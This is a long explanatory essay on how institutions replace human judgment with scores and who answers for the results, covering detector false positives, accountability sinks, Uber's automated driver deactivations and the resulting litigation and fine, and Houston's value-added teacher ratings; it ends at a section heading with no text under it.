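# Scores in Place of Human Judgment in Management, Schools, Newsrooms and Government, and Who Answers for the Result

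## How a judgment becomes a score, and what it means to answer for one

A score is a number or category that a fixed procedure assigns to a person or a piece of work in place of a judgment of the case. Employers use scores to rank staff, schools to rate teachers and pupils, newsrooms to track what readers open, and public agencies to decide who receives money and who owes it. Some of these procedures are carried out on paper, but many now run in software, some of which consists of AI models. In any of these settings, the people affected by a score may have no way to talk to the people who chose the procedure.

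An overbooked flight has 180 seats and 183 passengers at the gate. If the gate attendant decides who stays behind, she asks who could wait until morning. She learns that a student has no plans until Monday, a woman is on her way to a funeral, and a family of four will not travel apart. After ten minutes she has chosen three people, and she can tell each of them why. If the airline uses software instead, the software ranks the passengers by frequent-flyer points and issues boarding passes to the top 180 in about a second. The woman going to the funeral stays behind because she flies twice a decade and has hardly any points.

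The funeral played no part because the points table has no column for it. The only reason the airline can give her is a number, and the attendant, who can see that something has gone wrong, has no authority to put it right. 250bpm's *Accountability sinks* reprints a passage in which Dan Davies, an economist and former banking regulator, describes almost the same scene. A passenger loses a seat to someone with more points, complains, and slowly realises that the attendant is only allowed to pass on what people higher up have decided.

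The airline and some of the passengers do benefit from the software. It is faster and applies one rule at every gate, so an attendant can no longer favour people who are well dressed or speak her language. It also leaves a record. Six months later an auditor can check who had how many points and whether the software sorted them correctly, whereas nobody can re-run a conversation at a gate. But the record covers only what the procedure took in, which includes the points and not the funeral. The review *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies* (2024) quotes Davies's argument that choosing what to measure also settles what to ignore. People then tend to dismiss whatever the model left out as soft and hard to quantify.

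### Metrics, detectors and automated verdicts

People encounter scores in three main forms. A **metric** is a score that an institution computes repeatedly to track performance, such as an article's page views or the growth in a class's test results. It builds up over months, and a manager usually reads it before it affects anyone.

A **detector** is software that estimates whether an AI system wrote a text. A student either wrote the essay or did not, so a detector can be wrong about a particular person in a way that a count of page views cannot.

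An **automated verdict** is an output that takes effect as the decision itself, such as a closed account or a debt notice. The procedure behind it may be crude. 250bpm describes a credit company whose plastic cards had room for 24 characters. Some applicants had longer names, and when employees raised the problem, the business side replied that such people were few and that the company would reject their applications. Applicants in good standing got no card and no explanation, though nobody had judged people with long names to be bad risks.

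The same number can move from one form to another without any change in how it is calculated. A customer rating is a metric while a manager reads it each month and talks to the worker. If the company has software close the account of anyone whose rating falls below a set value, the rating produces an automated verdict.

### Thresholds, false positives and base rates

Most scores come on a scale, and an institution has to choose the value at which it will act, called the **threshold**. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through an AI-writing detector, which rates each one from 0 to 100, and opens a case against any student whose essay reaches 80. If AI systems wrote 50 of the essays, the **base rate**, or the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present, is 5 percent. At a threshold of 80, the detector flags 45 of the 50 AI-written essays. It also flags 19 of the 950 that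 students wrote themselves. Those 19 are **false positives**, cases flagged even though the thing looked for is absent.

The university's detector wrongly flags only 2 percent of honest students, but of the 64 cases the university has opened, 19, or 30 percent, involve students who did nothing wrong. A disciplinary panel judging a flagged essay needs the 30 percent figure, the share of accused students who are innocent. That share depends heavily on the base rate, which is how many students cheated. The table varies only the base rate, with the detector still catching 90 percent of machine-written essays and wrongly flagging 2 percent of the others.

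| Base rate | Machine-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of accused students who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 16 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 69% |

Let *b* be the base rate of machine-written texts, *t* the share of them that the detector flags and *f* the share of human texts that it flags. The share of accusations that are false is then *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*]. A vendor can measure *t* and *f* on test essays, though the results may not carry over to other writers. The university seldom knows *b*, because it bought the detector to find out which essays a machine wrote. So even with a precise-looking error rate from the vendor, it may have no good idea how many of its accusations are false.

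Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. If the university lowers it to 60, the detector might catch 49 of the 50 machine-written essays and flag 95 of the honest ones. The university would then catch four more cheats but accuse 76 more honest students. Someone at the university, not the software, has to decide whether that trade is worth making, and students can reasonably ask that person to explain the decision.

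Metrics go wrong differently, because a number such as a teacher's growth score has no yes-or-no fact behind it that would make it simply true or false. But if the score moves by several points a year for reasons that have little to do with teaching, teachers close to a threshold will cross it by luck, and the institution will treat two nearly identical teachers in opposite ways. An automated verdict carries over any error in its inputs and takes effect before anyone can notice the error.

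### Why institutions adopt scores

Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) traces the demand for quantitative rigour in public life to political and social pressure. Porter, a historian of science, argues that officials reach for numbers when outsiders do not trust them. He disputes a common explanation, that officials copied measurement from the natural sciences because its success there had given it prestige.

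Porter's best case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, and which he discusses again in his article *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). For a long time the Corps worked inside a patronage system, in which the members of Congress who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and did not check its calculations closely. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it, which meant a benefit-cost ratio above one. The law by itself changed little at first, but more money brought stronger opponents, who attacked the Corps's numbers. Electricity companies objected to public power and argued that the Corps ignored how demand varies over the day. Railways, which stood to lose freight to canals, made the engineers explain their traffic forecasts and interest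 rates to congressional committees. The opponents won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend a decision by appealing to its own judgment.

A dispute between two federal agencies did more damage. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted to build on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance of irrigation and flood-control benefits would decide which agency got the project, but each agency counted benefits in its own way, and the two counts contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods looked like the only way to avoid another one. The agencies gave up some autonomy to get them and increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them.

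In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's interpretation. Regulators wanted standard categories, and the accountants largely lost. They set up their own standards board so that the federal Securities and Exchange Commission would not dictate everything to them. Porter sees their devotion to rules as a sign of weakness, because a profession with enough standing keeps the right to use its discretion. He calls the wider pattern a culture of suspicion, in which people reassure distrustful outsiders by limiting their own discretion.

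Porter's history draws on selected professions, and it explains why officials bind themselves to rules better than why they bind other people. In schools, Porter notes, mental testing helped to calm parents who thought their child deserved promotion, which fits the idea of scores as a defense against outsiders. But it also strengthened principals against teachers. A score that protects a manager from outsiders can take discretion away from the manager's staff, even when no one but the manager had distrusted them.

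Institutions also have better motives. In Porter and Florin's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter asks the reader to picture a welfare office where a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. The officials may respond to the suffering of people close to them, but applicants they see as different will do badly, even without ill will or corruption. A rule that nobody can bend enforces a kind of equality. Porter does not want rules alone and thinks professional discretion can temper them, but he is firm that discretion alone would be unfair.

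Efficiency is another motive. As 250bpm points out, an organisation that writes a procedure makes the decision once and applies it thousands of times. The procedure also preserves lessons from past cases that the person following it may never have heard of. None of these motives requires the score to be more accurate than the official it replaces. Whether it is more accurate is a question for experiments.

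People change their behavior once they know that a number decides something. **Campbell's law**, named after the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, holds that the more an institution uses a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. **Goodhart's law**, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this original wording. The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from a 1997 article on university audits by Marilyn Strathern, quoted in *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers.

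The two laws overlap but differ. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and his point was that the number stops tracking what it used to track. Campbell also worried about the activity being measured. He wrote in 1976 that achievement tests may be good indicators while teachers teach normally, but that once test scores become the goal, they lose that value and distort the teaching as well. He did not oppose measurement, and in a paper later reprinted in a journal, Campbell (2011) praised psychologists for their willingness to use, critically, measures they knew to be partly biased. Both laws describe tendencies, and neither specifies how fast a given score will lose its value.

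### Answerability, blame and liability

When a score does harm, people ask who is responsible, which can mean at least three things. **Answerability** is the duty to give reasons for a decision to the people it affects, and to change it if the reasons are inadequate. **Blame** is moral fault for a decision or its result. **Liability** is the legal duty to repair harm or bear a penalty.

Back at the gate, suppose the airline's software deletes the points of anyone who has recently changed surname. An analyst noticed this before release and let it through. A newly married passenger who had plenty of points loses her seat. The analyst is to blame, because he knew about the fault. The airline is liable, because it owes her whatever compensation the law sets for turning away a passenger with a valid ticket. The head of boarding policy is answerable, as the person who chose points as the rule,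 can explain that choice, and can find the passenger another seat and have the rule changed. The gate attendant, who gets most of the passengers' anger, is not to blame, liable or answerable.

*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, similarly divides public accountability into giving an account, facing questions and judgment from a forum, and facing consequences or correction. It notes that one of these can increase without the others. An institution may give long explanations that never lead to a penalty, or penalise people without asking them to explain anything.

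A runway collision at Los Angeles in 1991 shows that a person can account for a mistake without being punished for it. Robin Lee Wascher, an air traffic controller, cleared a jet to land on a runway where she had told a small commuter plane to wait. Thirty-five people died. As 250bpm retells it from an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Wascher worked out what had happened, went back to the tower and told her supervisor which plane the jet had hit. Months later she testified to the federal investigators. Nobody punished her, and no prosecutor charged anyone. Her colleagues insisted that any of them could have made the same mistake under that tower's working conditions. 250bpm argues that an honest account that leads to a second ground radar does far more for safety than firing her would have done. Wascher could explain what happened, but other people decided whether to buy radars.

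The opposite arrangement, in which someone bears the penalty but has little power over the system, may become a job. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Kyle Kingsbury expects companies to employ people as "meat shields" who are accountable for the machine-learning systems they supervise. His examples include the staff Meta hires to review automated moderation decisions, and lawyers whom courts penalise for filing falsehoods that a language model produced. The claim about employment is a forecast, but courts already penalise such lawyers. A human reviewer, someone an institution assigns to check a score before or after it takes effect, can easily end up in this position.

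One of Davies's stories shows why such a person is a weak safeguard. In April 1999 a cargo of 440 ground squirrels reached Schiphol Airport near Amsterdam without import papers. A Dutch government department ordered their destruction, and airport staff put them into an industrial shredder. The management of the airline KLM later called the order unethical. It said its employees had been formally correct to obey but had made an "assessment mistake". The last safeguard was therefore the hope that staff would refuse a government order. Davies thinks it unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth.

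Who gets blamed for a failure also depends on the level at which someone examines it. Davies's newsletter post *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* illustrates this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, an example borrowed from the political scientists Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart. An investigator can trace the loss to engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol who set aside warnings about rubber seals in the cold, or to poor communication between the contractor and NASA. Other possible causes are NASA's shift towards launching unless someone could identify a specific danger, and a budget contest that rewarded a busy launch schedule. All of these explanations can be true at once, and Davies adds that the choice of level tends to depend on whom the investigator would like to find responsible.

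### The accountability sink

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies (2025) uses the term **accountability sink** for an arrangement in which complaints about a decision cannot reach anyone able to change it. Davies applies the term to organisations that hand decisions to rule books and standard procedures, so that nobody can find the source of a mistake. For a sink to work, Davies writes, "it has to break a link" (p. 17, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*), which means stopping the affected person's feedback from influencing how the system operates. The gate attendant can listen to the passenger for an hour, but this won't change the points rule. Organisations still invite comments, but Davies remarks that "feedback" has come to mean messages that the people making decisions will probably ignore.

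On the same page, Davies proposes what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. A Working Library combines this with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's definition of an account as something one tells, and concludes that accountability needs both the power to change a decision and an understanding of what that power is for. The law describes answerability well, but it fits blame and liability much less well. Nobody could bring the squirrels back, but the officials who ordered their destruction were no less at fault. Courts can also make a company pay for a decision it can no longer undo.

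In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies described the sink slightly differently, as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". The two descriptions often fit the same arrangement, but not always. An agency head may sign a policy in public and never see a complaint about it, and a procedure with no obvious author may have an appeals desk that overturns its results every week. The condition about feedback is easier to check, because one can look for a complaint that changed something. It also distinguishes the sink from what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. With a sink, there may well be a responsible person, but the complaint never reaches them.

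Davies had meant to write a book about how dreadful all this was and how bad managers were. About a year in, he told Salon, he realised that a modern economy cannot run on individuals who take every decision personally and answer for each one. Managers receive far more information than they can use and have to cut it down. Some decisions also ought to be impersonal. People want a judge to apply the written law rather than decide each case on personal feeling. An arrangement that limits personal accountability may therefore be necessary, so Davies looked for a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

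His answer is again the feedback link. Without it, he argues, the upper levels of an organisation work from an increasingly inaccurate picture, and the people at the bottom find it intolerable that nobody listens to them. The review of his book gives Toyota's stop cord as an example of a working link. Any worker who sees a problem can pull the cord and halt the assembly line. The standard procedure still applies in nearly all cases, but workers can alert those above them to an exception. An airline could do something similar by letting gate attendants hold one seat back, or ring someone who can.

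The motives behind these sinks are less clear. Davies writes in his newsletter that managers build some on purpose, to protect themselves, while others result from making decisions on a very large scale, where the ordinary idea of accountability becomes hard to apply. The woman who missed the funeral cannot tell which kind she encountered. Perhaps the airline wanted to avoid complaints about its points rule, or perhaps nobody thought to give the attendant a number to call.

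## Uber: drivers removed by software

Uber drivers get all their Uber work through its app, so a driver who loses access to the account loses that income at once. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 software had suspended or closed drivers' accounts in Europe without anyone first looking at the case. Uber denies part of this and is contesting the fine. Three years earlier an Amsterdam appeal court had considered a harder case, in which Uber did employ people to check the software.

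### From a signal to a closed account

Software could take a driver off the app in two ways. The first began with suspected fraud. Uber's systems checked for needless detours that raised the fare and for drivers who accepted trips without meaning to complete them, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. When the software flagged a driver for this kind of behavior, it temporarily suspended the account without needing an employee's approval. Uber called this "waitlisting" and says the suspensions were usually brief.

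A fraud signal could also lead to the permanent closure of a driver's account, for which Uber described a longer process. *Uber judgment*, an account of the Amsterdam case by the law firm BDK Advokati, gives the steps Uber described to the court. A program called ERAF checked drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

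Uber also deactivated drivers with low passenger ratings, either temporarily or permanently, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection regulator. Ravia and Hammer write in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (2026) that permanent deactivation followed when a rating stayed low. Passengers supplied the ratings, but Uber chose to make them a condition of work and set the cutoff.

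A fraud flag can be plainly false, for example if a driver left the usual route because the road was closed. A low rating is harder to refute because it is an average of passengers' opinions. It may reflect rude behaviour, but it may also reflect traffic, a dirty pick-up point or a passenger's dislike of the driver's accent.

A driver can't challenge either without knowing what the company thinks happened. Uber sent each of the four drivers in the Amsterdam case a message saying it had deactivated their account because of fraudulent activities. BDK Advokati notes that three of the messages gave no details of the breach. The fourth driver learned which behaviour had led to the closure. Uber told all four that the decision was final and it would not reactivate their accounts.

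The App Drivers & Couriers Union, which brought the case, said the drivers denied the accusations, had seen none of the evidence and had no way to appeal. Uber had also not reported the alleged fraud to the police, according to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*. These were one side's allegations at the start of a lawsuit, but the messages support the complaint about missing details. Drivers would need those details to explain why a trip looked suspicious, for example because a road was closed.

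### The reviewers in Kraków

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The article restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and seriously affect a person. Uber replied that its decisions were not solely automated because its risk team in Kraków made them.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of the team's work. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers had not contested it, and under Dutch civil procedure a court treats an uncontested statement as proven. The rule works badly here because the drivers had never dealt with the team, and Uber held whatever records existed of what the team had read and considered.

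The same court had also ordered Uber to reinstate another group of drivers, some of whom Uber had accused of installing software to manipulate the app (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The court issued that order as a default judgment because Uber did not appear, so it did not examine Uber's claims about its reviewers.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the lower court's finding about the risk team. It held that Uber had not shown the reviewers' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, though it did not doubt that the team existed. Uber said the team investigated every fraud signal by hand, but the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and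 then based its decision on that conversation.

The court found that the decision had been exclusively automated for three of the four drivers. Nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with the fourth driver before closing the account. The court therefore found it plausible enough that a human had really intervened, and found no breach of Article 22 in that case.

An interview is imperfect evidence of real review, since an employee could study a driver's trip records carefully without calling the driver, or call and ignore the answer. But a conversation can bring in facts the software did not have, such as the closed road, and it leaves a trace that a court can check. The ruling concerned how Uber reached its decisions and did not establish that the three drivers were honest. A driver who did commit fraud has the same right to a lawful procedure.

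The court also ruled that Uber had wrongly refused the same three drivers' requests for information about automated decisions made about them. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for this information, including the logic involved. Uber argued that details of its anti-fraud methods were trade secrets, and that disclosing them could help drivers evade the methods and competitors copy them. The court answered that Uber had not even argued that a complete refusal was proportionate. In a companion case, which WageIndicator also summarises, other drivers sought data on their average ratings and on how Uber matched them with passengers and set prices.

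The drivers won in court but still did not get their explanation. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the penalty case concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. Personnel Today reported that Uber again cited trade secrets and said that "very specific circumstances" had led to the flags. The drivers' union, ADCU, wrote in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding the information to serve its business interests.

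### Why the word "solely" matters

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Losing one's income from a platform easily meets the second condition. But a company may automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person reach a human being, give their side and contest the result.

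Article 22 is easy to avoid if it is read literally. A company that lets software close accounts has to meet all these conditions, but if it hires one person to click "confirm" on each closure, it can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that none of them apply. The driver is then worse off than if the closure were openly automated, because the software still decides in practice, but the driver has lost the right to contest the decision and the best ground for demanding to know the logic behind it.

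European guidelines on the article are meant to prevent this. According to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a company blog post, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and looks at the data on the individual case. The Dutch authority went slightly further in a draft it opened for consultation in March 2025. Reviewers must be able to overrule the software and must do so when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

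This test is sensible but hard to apply from outside. Suppose a reviewer has to clear 200 fraud flags in an eight-hour shift. That leaves less than two and a half minutes for each, hardly enough to open the trip record, let alone call the driver. The reviewer may have full authority on paper and never use it. If the company's records list all 200 flags as upheld, the software may have been right every time, or the reviewer may have stopped checking. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the cases to find out. Researchers have run experiments on how well people check such outputs.

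The timing of the review also matters. A driver who appeals after losing the account may get it back, but earns nothing through Uber while waiting. According to the Kaamel post, the original decision is still automated even if the driver can appeal it. Uber's current policies include both human review and a way to dispute suspensions, and how much they protect a driver depends on which of the two happens before the account is shut off.

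### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch authority's case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of French drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there and the GDPR gives the lead to the regulator of the country where a company is based. The Dutch decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority announced it four days later.

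The authority found Uber in breach for making fully automated decisions with serious consequences and for not telling drivers enough about that automation. The first finding goes further than the court's in 2023, which concerned reviewers who existed but seemed to make no difference. CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the suspensions for suspected fraud and the deactivations for low ratings. In the statement Sterling quotes, Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income".

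Accounts of the decision differ on some basic facts. Most place the conduct between 2018 and 2022, but The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* gives 2020 to 2022. The number of drivers causes more confusion. The complaint came from 171 French drivers, which CNIL gives as more than 170, but the headline of TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'* gives 171 as the number of drivers Uber suspended. The complaint also covered other matters, including transfers of data out of the European Union, so the number of people who joined it is a poor guide to how many accounts the software closed.

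Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, a single year of the period. That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been far more common. The authority has not published a total, so nobody outside Uber and the regulators can say how many people were affected.

Uber uses the figure to argue that the fine is out of proportion. Divided among 126 drivers, it comes to about €6.5 million each. But the authority did not calculate it per driver, because European regulators start from a company's worldwide turnover and may fine up to 4 percent of it. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the fine is about 1.85 percent, a little under half the maximum. Such a fine is meant to be large enough for a big company to notice, so its size is poor evidence of how much harm the company did.

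None of the money compensates the drivers, who need a separate claim for that. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Sterling that it was preparing one. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) reports a different claim, a collective one over Uber's pay-setting algorithm.

### What Uber disputes

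Uber says it never automated a permanent deactivation, but the authority says software permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Neither side has published the full decision, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence. The temporary suspensions are less contested, and Uber mainly says that they were short.

The company also says the authority punished it for policies it gave up long ago. It stopped the fraud waitlisting in 2021 and the deactivations for low ratings in 2022, a spokesperson said in Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). This is a fair point about the size of the penalty, but the changes came too late for a driver who lost an account in 2019. The drivers' complaints may have had some effect, since Uber changed both practices after the French complaint and the Amsterdam lawsuit had begun, though the company has not said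 that either was the reason.

Reports disagree on whether Uber has filed its appeal. Sterling wrote on 21 August that Uber would appeal, and The Next Web reported that it had not said when. Vimal (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*, quotes a spokesperson saying Uber "will appeal", but also states that it has already filed. PPC Land says the same. Uber is still contesting the authority's two previous fines, of €10 million and €290 million, which came from the same French complaint.

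The appeal could well reduce the fine. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. Even if Uber partly won on the low-rated drivers, the suspensions for suspected fraud would still have to be decided. Those are harder to judge because Uber had a good reason to act fast.

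### The case for automated fraud control

Drivers who repeatedly accept trips and don't complete them leave passengers waiting, and those who take needless detours overcharge people who may never notice. Software can check every trip by the same rules, at any hour, and stop the account after the third suspicious trip instead of the thirtieth. If an employee has to review the case first, the company must either keep reviewers on duty around the clock or let suspected drivers keep working until someone is free. Banks block a payment card on suspicion before contacting the customer, and few customers would want them to ask first.

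The argument is strongest for a short suspension that a person soon reviews. It weakens as the suspension lengthens, because drivers, unlike most bank customers, lose a day's pay for each day they wait. Uber could meet part of this objection by compensating drivers it suspends and then clears, which would also give it a reason to find its mistakes quickly.

The argument is weak for low ratings. A rating builds up over many trips, so there is no need to act on it within the hour. An employee could read the comments, ask the driver about them and still close the account by the end of the week. Uber puts the number of deactivations at 126 a year across Europe, so reviewing each one would have cost the company very little.

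Uber's argument for secrecy also has some merit. If drivers knew that the software flags any route 20 percent longer than the shortest one, a dishonest driver could take routes 19 percent longer and avoid being flagged. But a company can tell a driver which trip looked suspicious, and why, without revealing the threshold.

Fraud software has the same base-rate problem as the university's essay detector. If few drivers cheat, most of those it suspends may be honest, even if it seldom flags an honest driver. The system may be worth having if a reviewer clears the honest drivers within an hour, but it isn't if the reviewer confirms whatever the software reports. Neither the court's ruling nor the accounts of the fine give Uber's error rates.

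A US survey offers some evidence on mistaken removals, though not on Uber's European systems. For *The Gig Trap*, Human Rights Watch (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas who worked for Uber and similar companies. About 40 had lost access to an account at some point, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them of wrongdoing.

That is a high share, but the survey cannot give an error rate for the industry, because the respondents were not a random sample and reported on their own cases. With about 40 people in the group, chance could move the result by some 15 percentage points either way. Workers with a grievance may be keener to answer such a survey, which would inflate the share, but counting only mistakes that a company admitted would lower it. The survey does show that some workers lost their accounts over accusations that the companies later dropped.

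### Two newer laws

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses the weakness in Article 22 by leaving out the word "solely". Under its Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The people overseeing the automated systems must have the competence and authority to override them. Article 11 requires platforms to give reasons and, in principle, to send a precise written reply within two weeks when a worker asks for a review. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

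Under the directive, the company must have a person decide, so the French driver no longer has to prove that software acted alone. The rule also covers suspensions, so it seems to prohibit quick automated holds even in fraud cases, where they are easiest to defend. It does not entirely solve the problem of the nominal reviewer, because a person who approves 200 suspensions a shift has formally made 200 decisions. Much will depend on whether national authorities ask for evidence of how reviewers work.

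Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it, PPC Land reports. If the proposal becomes law, platform workers will rely more on the directive.

California has taken a different approach with SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2027. The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer may rely primarily on such a system only if a person first corroborates its output with other evidence.

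Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner was idle for 90 minutes. If the dismissal goes out automatically, the employer has relied solely on the software and violated SB 947. If a manager reads the software's report and signs it, the employer has still relied primarily on the report, so SB 947 requires the manager to look for other evidence that supports it. The manager may then learn from the shift supervisor that the conveyor had broken down. Under Article 22, by contrast, a company gains by adding a nominal reviewer because it can say that a person decided.

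The word "primarily" is the weak point, because an employer can claim that the idle time was one of several factors and that the manager's general impression of the packer counted for more. Like the Uber drivers, a worker who wants to dispute this will need to know how the employer made the decision.

SB 947 is also narrower than its predecessor, SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Newsom accepted that employers can misuse automated systems but objected that the bill did not focus on those misuses. It would have required notices from any business that used even harmless tools, and he thought it restricted useful ones too broadly. He also wanted to see first what the state's new privacy regulations would achieve. Business groups had made similar objections about cost and paperwork. The complaint about notices is reasonable, since a worker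 who receives one for every scheduling program will soon stop reading them, but it does not apply to requiring a human check before a dismissal.

SB 947, the narrower law, excludes independent contractors. California treats most app-based drivers as contractors under Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020 after Uber and other platforms campaigned for it. SB 947 gives an Uber driver in Los Angeles none of the rights that a driver in Lyon will have once France puts the directive into national law: a human decision before a suspension, reasons, and a written answer if she asks for a review.

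## Houston schools: teachers judged by a growth score

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District (HISD) in Texas rated many of its teachers with a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. SAS kept the calculations secret, so the district could not have explained the scores to its teachers, whereas Uber knew how its fraud software worked but declined to tell its drivers. The district used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts. In 2017 a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores.

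### How a value-added score works

Raw test results are a poor way to compare teachers, because some classes start the year far behind others. **Value-added scoring** is meant to correct for this. A statistician predicts each pupil's result from earlier tests, and sometimes from other facts about the pupil, and compares it with the actual result. The teacher gets the credit or blame for the average difference across their pupils.

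The difference can also include the effects of anything the model leaves out. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) gives class size and private tutoring as examples.

Houston scored teachers with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, EVAAS broadly compared the academic growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. The result was then divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the result typically varies by chance. The district called this ratio the Teacher Gain Index and converted it into one of five ratings.

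| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

In a simplified example, a class of 25 finishes 3 points below prediction on average, and individual pupils' results vary by about 10 points around their predicted scores. The average of 25 results varies much less than a single result, with a standard error of 10/√25, or 2 points. Dividing −3 by this standard error gives an index of −1.5, and the teacher's rating is "Below".

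Some of that may be bad luck. If a teacher is exactly average and chance errors follow the normal curve, her index will fall below −1 about 16% of the time and below −2 about 2% of the time. Among 1,000 such teachers, roughly 160 would receive one of the two lowest ratings in a given year. This is not the district's error rate, because Houston's teachers were not all average.

The index also depends on how many pupils a teacher has. Suppose a colleague's 100 pupils, spread over four classes, also finish 3 points short. Her standard error is only 1 point, so her index is −3 and her rating is "Well below". Both teachers' pupils fell short by the same amount, but chance is a less likely explanation with 100 pupils. A principal who reads the index as a measure of how badly someone teaches will therefore misjudge the second teacher.

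### How the ratings fed into dismissals

From 2012 to 2014, pupils' results made up half of a Houston teacher's appraisal, and observed teaching and professional conduct made up the rest. In 2012 the district added low growth on value-added data to its reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of its ineffective teachers, defined as those with an index of −2.00 or lower, and judged principals partly on whether the goal was met. The teacher at −1.5 would have had a poor rating but not counted towards the goal.

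The district reported that 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 percent of the ineffective teachers left in the three school years from 2011 to 2014, far short of 85 percent.

It is unclear how many of them left because of their scores. Zeph Capo, the president of the teachers' union, identified 12 members whose contracts he said the district had terminated for low scores, but all 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without termination proceedings. HISD confirmed that four teachers had received letters citing value-added scores as a reason for termination, and it approved severance packages for dozens of others whose pupils it said had made too little progress. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, writes that Houston dismissed 221 teachers in one year over their scores. Ravitch is a prominent critic of such systems, and the figure does not appear in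 the court's opinion.

The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to match their classroom ratings to EVAAS scores. HISD denied having such a policy, and the court left the question open because the evidence conflicted. If the allegation was true, a principal who had watched a good lesson could have been pressed to mark it down because the teacher's score was low, and the observation would not have been a check on the score.

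### What the court decided

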